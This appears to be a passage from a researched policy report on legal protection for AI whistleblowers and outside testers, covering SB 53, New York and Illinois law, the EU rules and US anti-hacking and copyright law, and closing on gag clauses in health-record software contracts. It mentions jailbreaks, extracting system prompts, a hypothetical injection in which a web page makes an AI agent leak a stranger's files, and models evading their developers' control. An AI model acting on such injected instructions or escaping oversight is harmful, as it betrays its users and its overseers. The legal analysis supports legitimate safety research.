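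A covered employee may disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
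- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Leaving the drug allergy out of the summary is not on this list, so it would not qualify even if a frontier developer made the software. A hundred deaths from such omissions in different hospitals would probably not count as a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI adds that employees may struggle to estimate the size of a new kind of risk, and that this uncertainty could deter them from reporting it.

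Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, and other employees can do so under the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false now has a legal violation to report.

Under SB 53, covered employees can report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority". The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

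A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents these disclosures, so it breaks the law by writing such a clause even if it never enforces it. However, the state's fine for breaking whistleblower rules is negligible for a large developer. It is at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules.

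An employee's own lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent. If the employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can also block the punishment while the case is pending, and must consider how the punishment might frighten other staff.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter.

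### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower protection. An earlier version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the section's removal to amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it earlier. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

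One of those laws, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, is more useful than SB 53 for reporting ordinary flaws. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to New York State's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). It sets no minimum number of deaths, so an employee could use it to report the missing allergy. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors, according to Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022).

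Employees can go to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before contacting a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger. Section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly ban secrecy clauses, so an employee might still worry about being sued for breach of contract.

Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, with the same definition of covered employees and the same threshold for catastrophic risk, but adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures.

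Illinois's ban on secrecy clauses has a wider effect than California's. Both states forbid frontier developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from using the state's general whistleblower law. California's general law covers only suspected illegality, whereas Illinois's also covers substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. A covered employee in Illinois could therefore report such a danger even if it broke no law and threatened far fewer than 50 people, and the developer could not use a contract to prevent the report. Illinois and New York are both exceptions among states that otherwise protect only reports of illegality, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only one.

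The Illinois act does not give employees a right to sue under it, and its list of penalties does not cover violations of the whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on the general whistleblower law. The act amends that law to forbid retaliation for disclosing a violation of the AI rules "in good faith". The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect someone who told a journalist about a violation, but courts have not yet had to decide whether it does.

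The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but employees make their reports under Section 20. An employee who wants a report to stay confidential might want a lawyer to check whether the exemption covers it before submitting it.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many areas, including product safety and medical devices. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reports in November 2025.

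The directive covers more kinds of people than SB 53. It includes current and former workers, the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, provided they learned of the breach through work. This should include many people who evaluate models under contract, but probably not outside researchers who have no working relationship with the developer.

A person may report an actual or likely breach, or an attempt to hide one. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts, even if it does not clearly violate the rule's wording. The directive would still not cover a danger that falls under no EU rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A delay would narrow what employees can report under the Act, because nobody can breach a duty before it applies.

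Under the directive, workers can report inside the company or directly to a public authority. They can go public if an authority fails to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also go public in a few other cases, such as when a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation.

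Contracts cannot waive these rights. A person is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Each member state writes its own law to carry out the directive, so procedures and penalties differ.

| Law | Who can report | What they can disclose | To whom | Effect on secrecy clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
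| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Developer may not make or enforce them |
| New York, section 740 alongside the RAISE Act | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Suspected illegality; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | No express ban |
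| Illinois, AI act | Same group as California | Catastrophic risks; violations of the act | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | Developer may not make or enforce them |
| Illinois, general law | Employees in any industry | Suspected illegality; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, supervisors | Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees |
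| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of EU rules | The employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Cannot waive the rights |

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists sponsors from both parties and a companion House bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that both proposals were still pending on 20 August 2026 and that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

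*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) examines the bill for two organisations that support it with changes: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps AI company insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This could cover the missing allergy.

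Employees could make protected reports to a federal regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with the authority to act. The employer could not enforce an NDA against a protected report or force a dispute into private arbitration. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, along with double back pay and damages.

The bill leaves out many evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see a developer hide bad results, but has a contract only with the testing organisation. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Experience with financial whistleblowers suggests that such definitions matter. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary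 rather than the public company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could also require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company that learned about missing allergies could add a small warning to its user manual and argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the phrase.

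They are also concerned about their equity. In self-reported data, the median pay of Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether compensation for retaliation includes unvested equity, and the bill does not settle this. Employees on work visas could also lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

The bill makes intimidating NDAs unenforceable against people who have already reported, but it does not forbid companies to write them, so it does not help an employee who believes the NDA and stays silent. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on such NDAs, modelled on Rule 21F-17. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, fine companies that retaliate, and protect public disclosure when official channels fail or the danger is imminent.

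A separate House draft could weaken state protection by overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether its whistleblower provisions survived would depend on the wording Congress chose.

### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

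The timing justifies a closer look but does not prove retaliation. To judge whether OpenAI retaliated, outsiders would need evidence about when the discrimination complaint arose, who knew about her objections and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. Such evidence often stays private in employment disputes.

The case also shows that an employee's protection depends on what she reports. SB 53's protection for warnings about danger would probably not cover child-safety concerns about a consumer product, since they rarely involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's general law would protect her report if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch was illegal. Gitau and colleagues explain that if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, California presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

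### Arguments for confidentiality

Trade secrets and the details of unfixed flaws need protection from disclosure by employees as well as by outsiders. The California Legislature kept employees' reports out of public records because the reports could contain information that threatens public safety. Managers may also worry that people will stop speaking openly in meetings if a colleague might publish what they say.

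These arguments are stronger against publication than against a confidential report to a regulator. They also do little to justify a non-disparagement clause, since an ordinary NDA already protects technical secrets. The right-to-warn letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but called for freedom to criticise how they handled risk.

Employers can also object that an employee may see only part of the evidence. A tester who finds missing allergies may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Whistleblower laws usually require only a reasonable belief, so they protect some reports that turn out to be wrong. A stricter rule would make employees prove the danger before they could safely ask anyone to investigate it, and the company often holds the evidence they need.

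It is harder to agree on what should happen when a confidential report achieves nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee could therefore follow SB 53 exactly and see no change. Employers can argue that, even then, one person should not be free to publish a company's secrets. Gitau and colleagues argue that public disclosure should be protected as a last resort, except for classified information. The EU already allows such disclosure for breaches of its rules, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go public.

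## Do anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws make AI testing illegal?

An outside researcher who tests an AI system from their own account is probably not breaking the main US anti-hacking or anti-circumvention statute, even if the test breaches the provider's terms. The risk grows if the researcher accesses other people's data, or uses the system again after the company has told them to stay away. Most of the relevant court cases concern databases and ordinary websites, so applying them to chatbots involves some guesswork.

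### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, including an AI company's servers. Whether it covers an AI test depends on what its terms "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access" mean.

The Act does not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply it to people who have no permission to use the computer at all, such as a stranger who logs in with a stolen password. A person exceeds authorized access if they have permission to use a computer but use it to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Courts disagreed for years about what "entitled" meant, and some held that people lost their entitlement when they used information for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a company could make almost any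 test a crime by forbidding it in its usage policy.

Academic researchers challenged that reading in Sandvig v. Barr. To find out whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender, they planned to give the sites false information about invented job seekers. The sites' terms forbade this, so the researchers sued the government to establish that prosecutors could not charge them. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. A bias test of an AI system works similarly, since the tester describes invented people and compares how the system treats them. But other judges do not have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

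The Supreme Court considered the phrase "exceeds authorized access" the next year, in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA. Under the ruling, a person who is allowed to enter a particular file, folder or database does not violate the statute by entering it for a forbidden reason. The majority warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people, such as those who violate a website's terms of service.

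In a footnote to Van Buren, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. A rule that puts certain files completely off limits might therefore still support a claim under the anti-hacking law, but a rule about how someone may use a service that is open to them looks like a much weaker basis for one after the decision.

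### Could a forbidden prompt be a crime?

A researcher with a valid account might test the hospital software that sometimes leaves out a patient's allergy by submitting a thousand invented patient records, even though the terms forbid automated testing. Under Van Buren, this is very unlikely to be a crime, because the researcher has permission to use the service and receives only summaries of the records the researcher submitted.

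A jailbreak is a slightly harder case. If a user gets a chatbot to write something offensive, the chatbot has generated new text, and the user has not opened someone else's file. But a prompt can also draw out information the company meant to restrict, such as another patient's record. A prosecutor could argue that the researcher bypassed a restriction on access to that record. The researcher would have a better defence if the record appeared unexpectedly than if they had set out to obtain it.

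Tests of AI agents, which can read email or run programs for a user, may involve someone else's computer. For example, a researcher might hide instructions in a web page that cause a stranger's AI agent to send the researcher the stranger's files. The stranger never agreed to the test, so the AI company's permission might not be enough. Another part of the CFAA prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by attacking only agents and accounts they control.

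Returning after a ban is also risky. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and changed its internet addresses to get around a block. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the company acted without authorization once it received the letter. The court also said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after an automatic suspension might argue that no person at the company told them to stay away, but that argument would fail if the company had sent them a letter.

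The US Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. It also warned that calling something research does not protect a person who looks for flaws to extort money from a system's owner.

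The wording about security flaws may not cover a test for racial bias or missing allergies. Another part of the policy is more useful to those testers because it directs prosecutors not to bring a case just because someone broke the terms of a web service that is open to the public. The policy's example is fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites. A public chatbot seems to be such a service. However, the policy is internal guidance that the department can change. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, or companies that bring civil suits.

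A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A few hundred prompts would rarely cost that much to answer, but the company might also count what it spent investigating them.

### Why the company can still sue for breach of contract

A test can be lawful under the CFAA and still breach the terms of service. The CFAA addresses whether the researcher had authorization to use the computer, and none of these limits on it makes the researcher's contractual promises unenforceable.

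In April 2022, a federal appeals court found that the company hiQ Labs probably did not violate the CFAA by collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles, because anyone could view them without logging in. That November, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had nevertheless broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake accounts. The companies then settled, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping. hiQ was a business that sold what it learned from the data, so a court might well award less against an academic who ran a small test. A company normally has to prove its financial loss from a breach, and a few embarrassing answers from a chatbot may not have caused any.

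### What section 1201 forbids, and who can get an exemption

Section 1201 is the US ban on circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the measure must "effectively" control access, which means that in ordinary operation a person needs to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is a clear example. To violate the ban, a person must circumvent such a measure without the owner's authority, for instance by decrypting the work or by bypassing or disabling the measure.

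Under the text of section 1201, someone who breaks a digital lock to study a program can violate the ban even if they copy nothing afterwards and copyright law permits the study itself. The statute has some permanent exemptions, including one for security testing. But that exemption requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, so it is of little use to testers the company has not invited.

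Congress also allowed for temporary exemptions, which last three years. Supporters file a petition and then submit evidence, opponents reply, and the Copyright Office holds hearings. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

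Supporters have to show four things:

- at least some of the works involved have copyright protection
- the planned use is likely to be lawful under copyright law
- section 1201, and not something else, is what prevents that use
- the harm is happening now or is likely within the next three years

The evidence must show that all this is more likely than not. The Register does not favor supporters when the law is unclear, and does not count "mere inconveniences" as harm. This standard is hard to meet for researchers whose complaint is that people are afraid to act.

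Even a successful petition gives limited protection. The Librarian can permit circumvention but not the distribution of tools made for it. The Librarian also cannot release anyone from a contract or from other laws, so an exemption would not help a researcher whose account the company had closed.

### The security-research exemption

Security researchers first won a broad temporary exemption from the anti-circumvention law in 2015, after facing legal threats over their work. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices, but the Librarian of Congress delayed most of it for a year. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting and comply with every other law.

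In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices and added computers, systems and networks whose owner or operator consents to the research. In 2021 the Librarian dropped the requirement to comply with every other law. Under the old rule, a researcher who committed a minor breach of an unrelated law could have lost the exemption and faced much heavier liability under section 1201. The current version instead includes a warning that researchers may still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

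Two conditions make the exemption a poor fit for much AI testing. First, the research must concern a "security flaw or vulnerability". A way to make the hospital software reveal another patient's record is plainly a security flaw. If the software recommends less pain relief for Black patients or overlooks an allergy, the fault may be dangerous, but it involves no break-in and does not fit the usual meaning of a security flaw. In 2024 the Justice Department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office that the exemption covered many kinds of AI security research but might not extend to research on bias and other harmful output.

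The other condition is that researchers work on a device they acquired lawfully, or on someone else's system with the owner's or operator's permission. ChatGPT and similar products run on the company's servers. An uninvited tester doesn't meet the condition, because they have not acquired those servers or received permission to bypass their access controls.

### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

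In the proceeding that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The Copyright Office called the proposal Class 4. Weiss filed a short petition and a later reply but did not take part in the hearing. Most of the case came from others, including HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security interests; and academics at MIT, Princeton and Stanford.

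These supporters asked for a broader exemption than Weiss had requested. It would cover good-faith "AI trustworthiness research", including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. They argued that companies' account requirements, limits on use and safety filters might all count as technical locks. If so, a researcher who got around them could face a claim under section 1201, and the security-research exemption might not apply. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the office to stress the value of such research.

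The opponents were mostly from the entertainment business. They included trade groups for film, music, video games and news; two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and ACT, an association of app developers. No large AI developer appears under its own name in the Copyright Office's list of opponents.

The opponents first objected that the proposal was too broad. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so the disc-licensing bodies feared that someone could break copy protection and call it AI research. A lawyer for the film, music and other trade groups told the hearing that the wording could cover "any computer under the sun". The opponents also argued that supporters had not identified any real lock that researchers needed to break. They said the obstacle was the terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power over. They added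 that lawmakers were still working out how to regulate AI, and that a copyright proceeding should not act before them.

The first objection had some merit against the original wording, which covered any device on which an AI system operates. But the Register could narrow proposals, and she considered only generative AI systems that a company runs on its own servers and offers over the internet, since nearly all the evidence concerned such systems. This largely removed the concern about disc players. The proposal failed because of the other objection, that no lock was involved.

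### Why NTIA supported the exemption

NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), a letter to the Register of Copyrights, recommended an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It left out the condition about lawfully acquired devices and the operator's permission because most of the research in question took place on company servers without the company's approval.

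NTIA did not accept all of the researchers' arguments. It agreed with the opponents that terms of service are not technical locks. It also concluded that a banned user who opens a new account has not circumvented a lock, because the new account is valid. Otherwise, anyone who rejoined an online service after a suspension could violate section 1201, and some ordinary disputes with websites might become criminal cases. NTIA cited Sandvig and Van Buren as cases in which courts refused to read the CFAA that broadly.

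But NTIA thought that some jailbreaks could count as circumvention. Its example was a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Copyright could protect these instructions. If the company has trained the model not to reveal them, a user who extracts them with a jailbreak may have bypassed a technical control on access to a copyrighted work.

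NTIA also found enough evidence that section 1201 discouraged research. It relied on statements from academics in the field and on the open letter by Longpre and others. User agreements did not change its view, because a researcher might accept the risk of a contract dispute but not the much larger liability under section 1201. If the Register would not recommend a new exemption, NTIA wanted her to interpret the security-research exemption to include at least some tests for bias and harmful output.

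### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but Perlmutter examined three kinds of supposed lock and concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way.

The Register of Copyrights first considered accounts. A login system controls access, so a researcher who hacked into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described logging in with valid details and then breaking the rules, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. The Register found that section 1201 did not cover the researchers' conduct, but added that she was not approving of it.

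Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Users can obey them by waiting a little longer after each error, and the Register noted that OpenAI's own instructions show how to do this. Some researchers instead switch between internet addresses. The Register had little evidence on this but thought it was probably not circumvention either, and cited a 2016 case in which a court had rejected a similar claim of circumvention.

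The last group was safety measures, which included filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions to the model, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. The Register reasoned that none of these requires a user to supply a key. Many different prompts pass the filters, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The safeguards also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so they resemble a judgment about content more than a lock that opens with the right key. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody made a special effort to evade them. In another, a set of safeguards blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones.

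A similar problem affected the argument about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. But this could happen by accident, when a customer was only adapting the model to a harmless task, so the Register doubted that the safety training was an effective lock.

The U.S. Copyright Office also found little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped any particular study. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspension, and it did not mention fear of copyright law. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, opened two more accounts and completed the project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201. The Register said that supporters did not necessarily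 need to produce a threatening letter, but without one or some other concrete example, she saw no objective reason to fear the statute.

The Register and NTIA reviewed much the same evidence but disagreed about how much was enough. NTIA accepted general statements from people who knew the field, while the Register wanted an example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. Her approach fits the wording of the test better, since supporters have to prove what caused the harm, but it also makes some real harm almost impossible to prove. A university lawyer who advises against a project may mention the contract, the CFAA and section 1201 together, and the researcher may never know which mattered most.

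She also declined to expand the security-research exemption. Nobody had formally asked her to, and the exemption would still have required the server owner's permission. Removing that condition would have worried her, because the exemption would then cover machines that researchers had no legal right to enter. She thought the cost of answering large numbers of prompts might also affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services.

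### Why the refusal was also a partial win

To get an exemption, the researchers had to argue that their own methods might be illegal, because they would not need an exemption if those methods did not circumvent a lock. NTIA pointed out that this gives neither side much reason to explain the law's limits, and urged the Register to explain them. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics had also asked for a clear statement if section 1201 did not cover the measures they listed.

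Some researchers called the refusal a partial win because the petitioners still got much of what they asked for. Researchers can now cite an official analysis in which ordinary jailbreak prompts, new accounts and waiting out a rate limit are unlikely to violate section 1201. The Register of Copyrights gave this as a reason against an exemption, since expressly permitting the research could have implied that similar work without an exemption was illegal, when it probably was not.

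The Register also identified the company's control over accounts as the main obstacle. The Register quoted a paper in which Longpre and colleagues, several of whom supported the petition, acknowledged that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions. This suggests that a promise not to close accounts would protect AI testers more than another copyright exemption would.

The Register's view is only a partial win, because it does not bind a court and much of it depends on the limited evidence she had. She did not decide whether copyright protects AI models themselves, or what would happen if a researcher broke a real lock on an AI program inside a car or a medical device. The security-research exemption might apply there if the researcher had lawfully acquired the device and was looking for a security flaw, but it would be less likely to cover a test for bias.

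The table combines her analysis with the CFAA cases. The answers are estimates except where a person plainly breaks in.

| What the tester does | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends forbidden prompts from a valid account | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | Breach |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Uncertain, and riskier after a personal warning | Probably no violation | Breach if the terms forbid it |
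| Switches internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Uncertain, especially after a block | Probably no violation | Often a breach |
| Uses a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt | Uncertain | The Register doubted it; NTIA thought it could be a violation | Usually a breach |
| Breaks into an account by guessing the password | Violation | Possible violation | Breach |

### The proceeding that opened in 2026

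The Copyright Office opened the next three-year proceeding on 9 June 2026, with petitions for new exemptions and renewals due on 24 August. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on 28 October that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption now has to go through the full process because opponents raised substantial objections. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that she plans to recommend renewing the security-research exemption. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

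The October notice also sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Published summaries do not yet show whether any of them covers AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office's overview identifies only Class 8, on repair. Gayed, an investment writer, mentions that class and five others, on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions and video games. None of the six is about testing AI systems, but neither source identifies the other four.

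The notice does address AI training. Gayed quotes a passage confirming that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets some academic researchers break locks on works to compile AI training data. The exemption helps people who build or study models from collections of books or films, but it doesn't permit anyone to test a company's chatbot.

If one of the remaining classes does cover AI research, its supporters have only until 7 December 2026 to file their first comments. Opponents' comments are due on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the proceeding, supporters must present their complete case in the first round, and replies cannot include new evidence. In 2024 the academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford filed their first comments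 in the reply round, which would be too late this time.

Supporters would also need different evidence, such as a study abandoned on legal advice about section 1201, a company's letter threatening to sue under it, or research on an AI product with an actual lock, like encrypted software on a device. More reports of suspensions would probably fail for the same reason as before. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, the ordinary process offers no new exemption for it before October 2030.

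### How European and British law differ

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" when the person gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its preamble, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not by itself make someone criminally liable. This is close to the result in Sandvig, but national laws differ and some may be stricter.

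EU copyright law also lets a lawful user of a computer program observe, study or test how it works while running it in the ways they are entitled to, and a contract cannot take this right away. US researchers do not have this right in the same form. Legislators wrote the rule with copies of software in mind, so it is less certain to help someone who uses a chatbot on a company's server. It also does not require the company to keep that person's account open.

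Britain kept a similar rule on studying software, but its Computer Misuse Act is harder on researchers. Parliament passed the Act in 1990 without a defence for good-faith research. It makes unauthorised access a crime if the person knows they lack permission, and prosecutors do not have to prove they bypassed a security measure. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for security researchers. If that defence covered only security flaws, a tester looking for bias or missing allergies could be left out, as under the American exemption.

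## What did the gag clauses in health-record software contracts do?

Gag clauses in contracts for electronic health records (EHRs) stopped many hospitals from describing dangerous software faults to anyone outside, including other hospitals with the same product. An EHR is a program that stores patients' histories and test results and lets clinicians order drugs and tests. Hospitals that bought one were free to use it, and their staff saw its faults daily. Related contract terms made the hospital and its clinicians responsible when the software went wrong. There is good evidence that these terms were common and that badly designed EHRs hurt patients, but the studies of harm did not measure how much of it resulted from hospitals' silence about faults.

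### How hospitals came to depend on a few vendors

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which promised payments through the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid to doctors and hospitals that installed electronic records. The government also certified products so that buyers could expect common standards. Senator Lamar Alexander told a Senate HELP Committee hearing that the payments had reached $30 billion by July 2015 and that half of doctors were paying penalties for not taking part (transcript in *Achieving the Promise of Health Information Technology*, 2017). *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (Khairat, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 94% of US hospitals had adopted a certified system.

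Two vendors, Epic and Cerner, held more than half the market in 2018, according to NC TraCS's *Study finds huge variability in task completion efficiency and accuracy*. Some hospitals had built their own software, but Khairat and colleagues expected nearly all of them to switch to a vendor's product.

A hospital that came to regret a secrecy clause could not easily change vendors. David Kendrick, a doctor who ran a record-sharing network in Oklahoma, told the senators that few vendors seemed to provide a working way to move data to a rival's product, although certification required one.

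### What the contracts restricted

Ross Koppel, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and the software designer David Kreda criticised these contracts in the medical journal JAMA in March 2009, soon after Congress approved the payments. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, they objected that most contracts barred hospitals from disclosing problems caused by the software, even to other customers using the same product.

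They also objected to "hold harmless" clauses, in which the hospital agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for software errors. Vendors relied on the legal doctrine of "learned intermediaries", which presumes that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can recognise and correct the software's medical mistakes. Koppel and Kreda gave examples of errors that are hard to catch. One program miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. A trauma team noticed, but if the team had not, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm. Other software wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies, and clinicians cannot easily notice that a warning is missing.

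Some vendors also required hospitals to cover the vendor's losses if an injured patient sued, even when the hospital had done nothing to cause the injury, according to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2010).

The secrecy and liability terms reinforced each other. A vendor that did not pay for injuries had less reason to fix the software fault that caused them, and the gag clause protected its reputation with future buyers. The hospital also had a reason to keep quiet, since a public account of the fault might help a patient sue it. In *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012, first released in 2011), a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that shifting liability to users discouraged them from sharing information.

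Many vendors also restricted the publication of screenshots, which are often the best evidence of a confusing display. A senior doctor at a Midwestern medical centre told Khairat and colleagues that the hospital's vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The doctor was not allowed to share the document that set out the vendor's limits, so researchers at other hospitals could not compare them with their own.

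In 2015 the news organisation Politico got hold of 11 contracts that six of the biggest vendors had signed with healthcare providers in Florida, California and New York City. Ten had gag clauses that a vendor could use to block the disclosure of large amounts of information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts*. The sample was not random and was too small to give a national percentage, but it shows that more than one vendor used these clauses.

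### How a missing test result could harm patients at several hospitals

Raj Ratwani directed a research centre on human factors at the hospital group MedStar Health. In a WBUR interview, *Design Flaws In Electronic Health Records Can Harm Patients, Study Finds* (2018), he described a display fault that shows what a gag clause could do.

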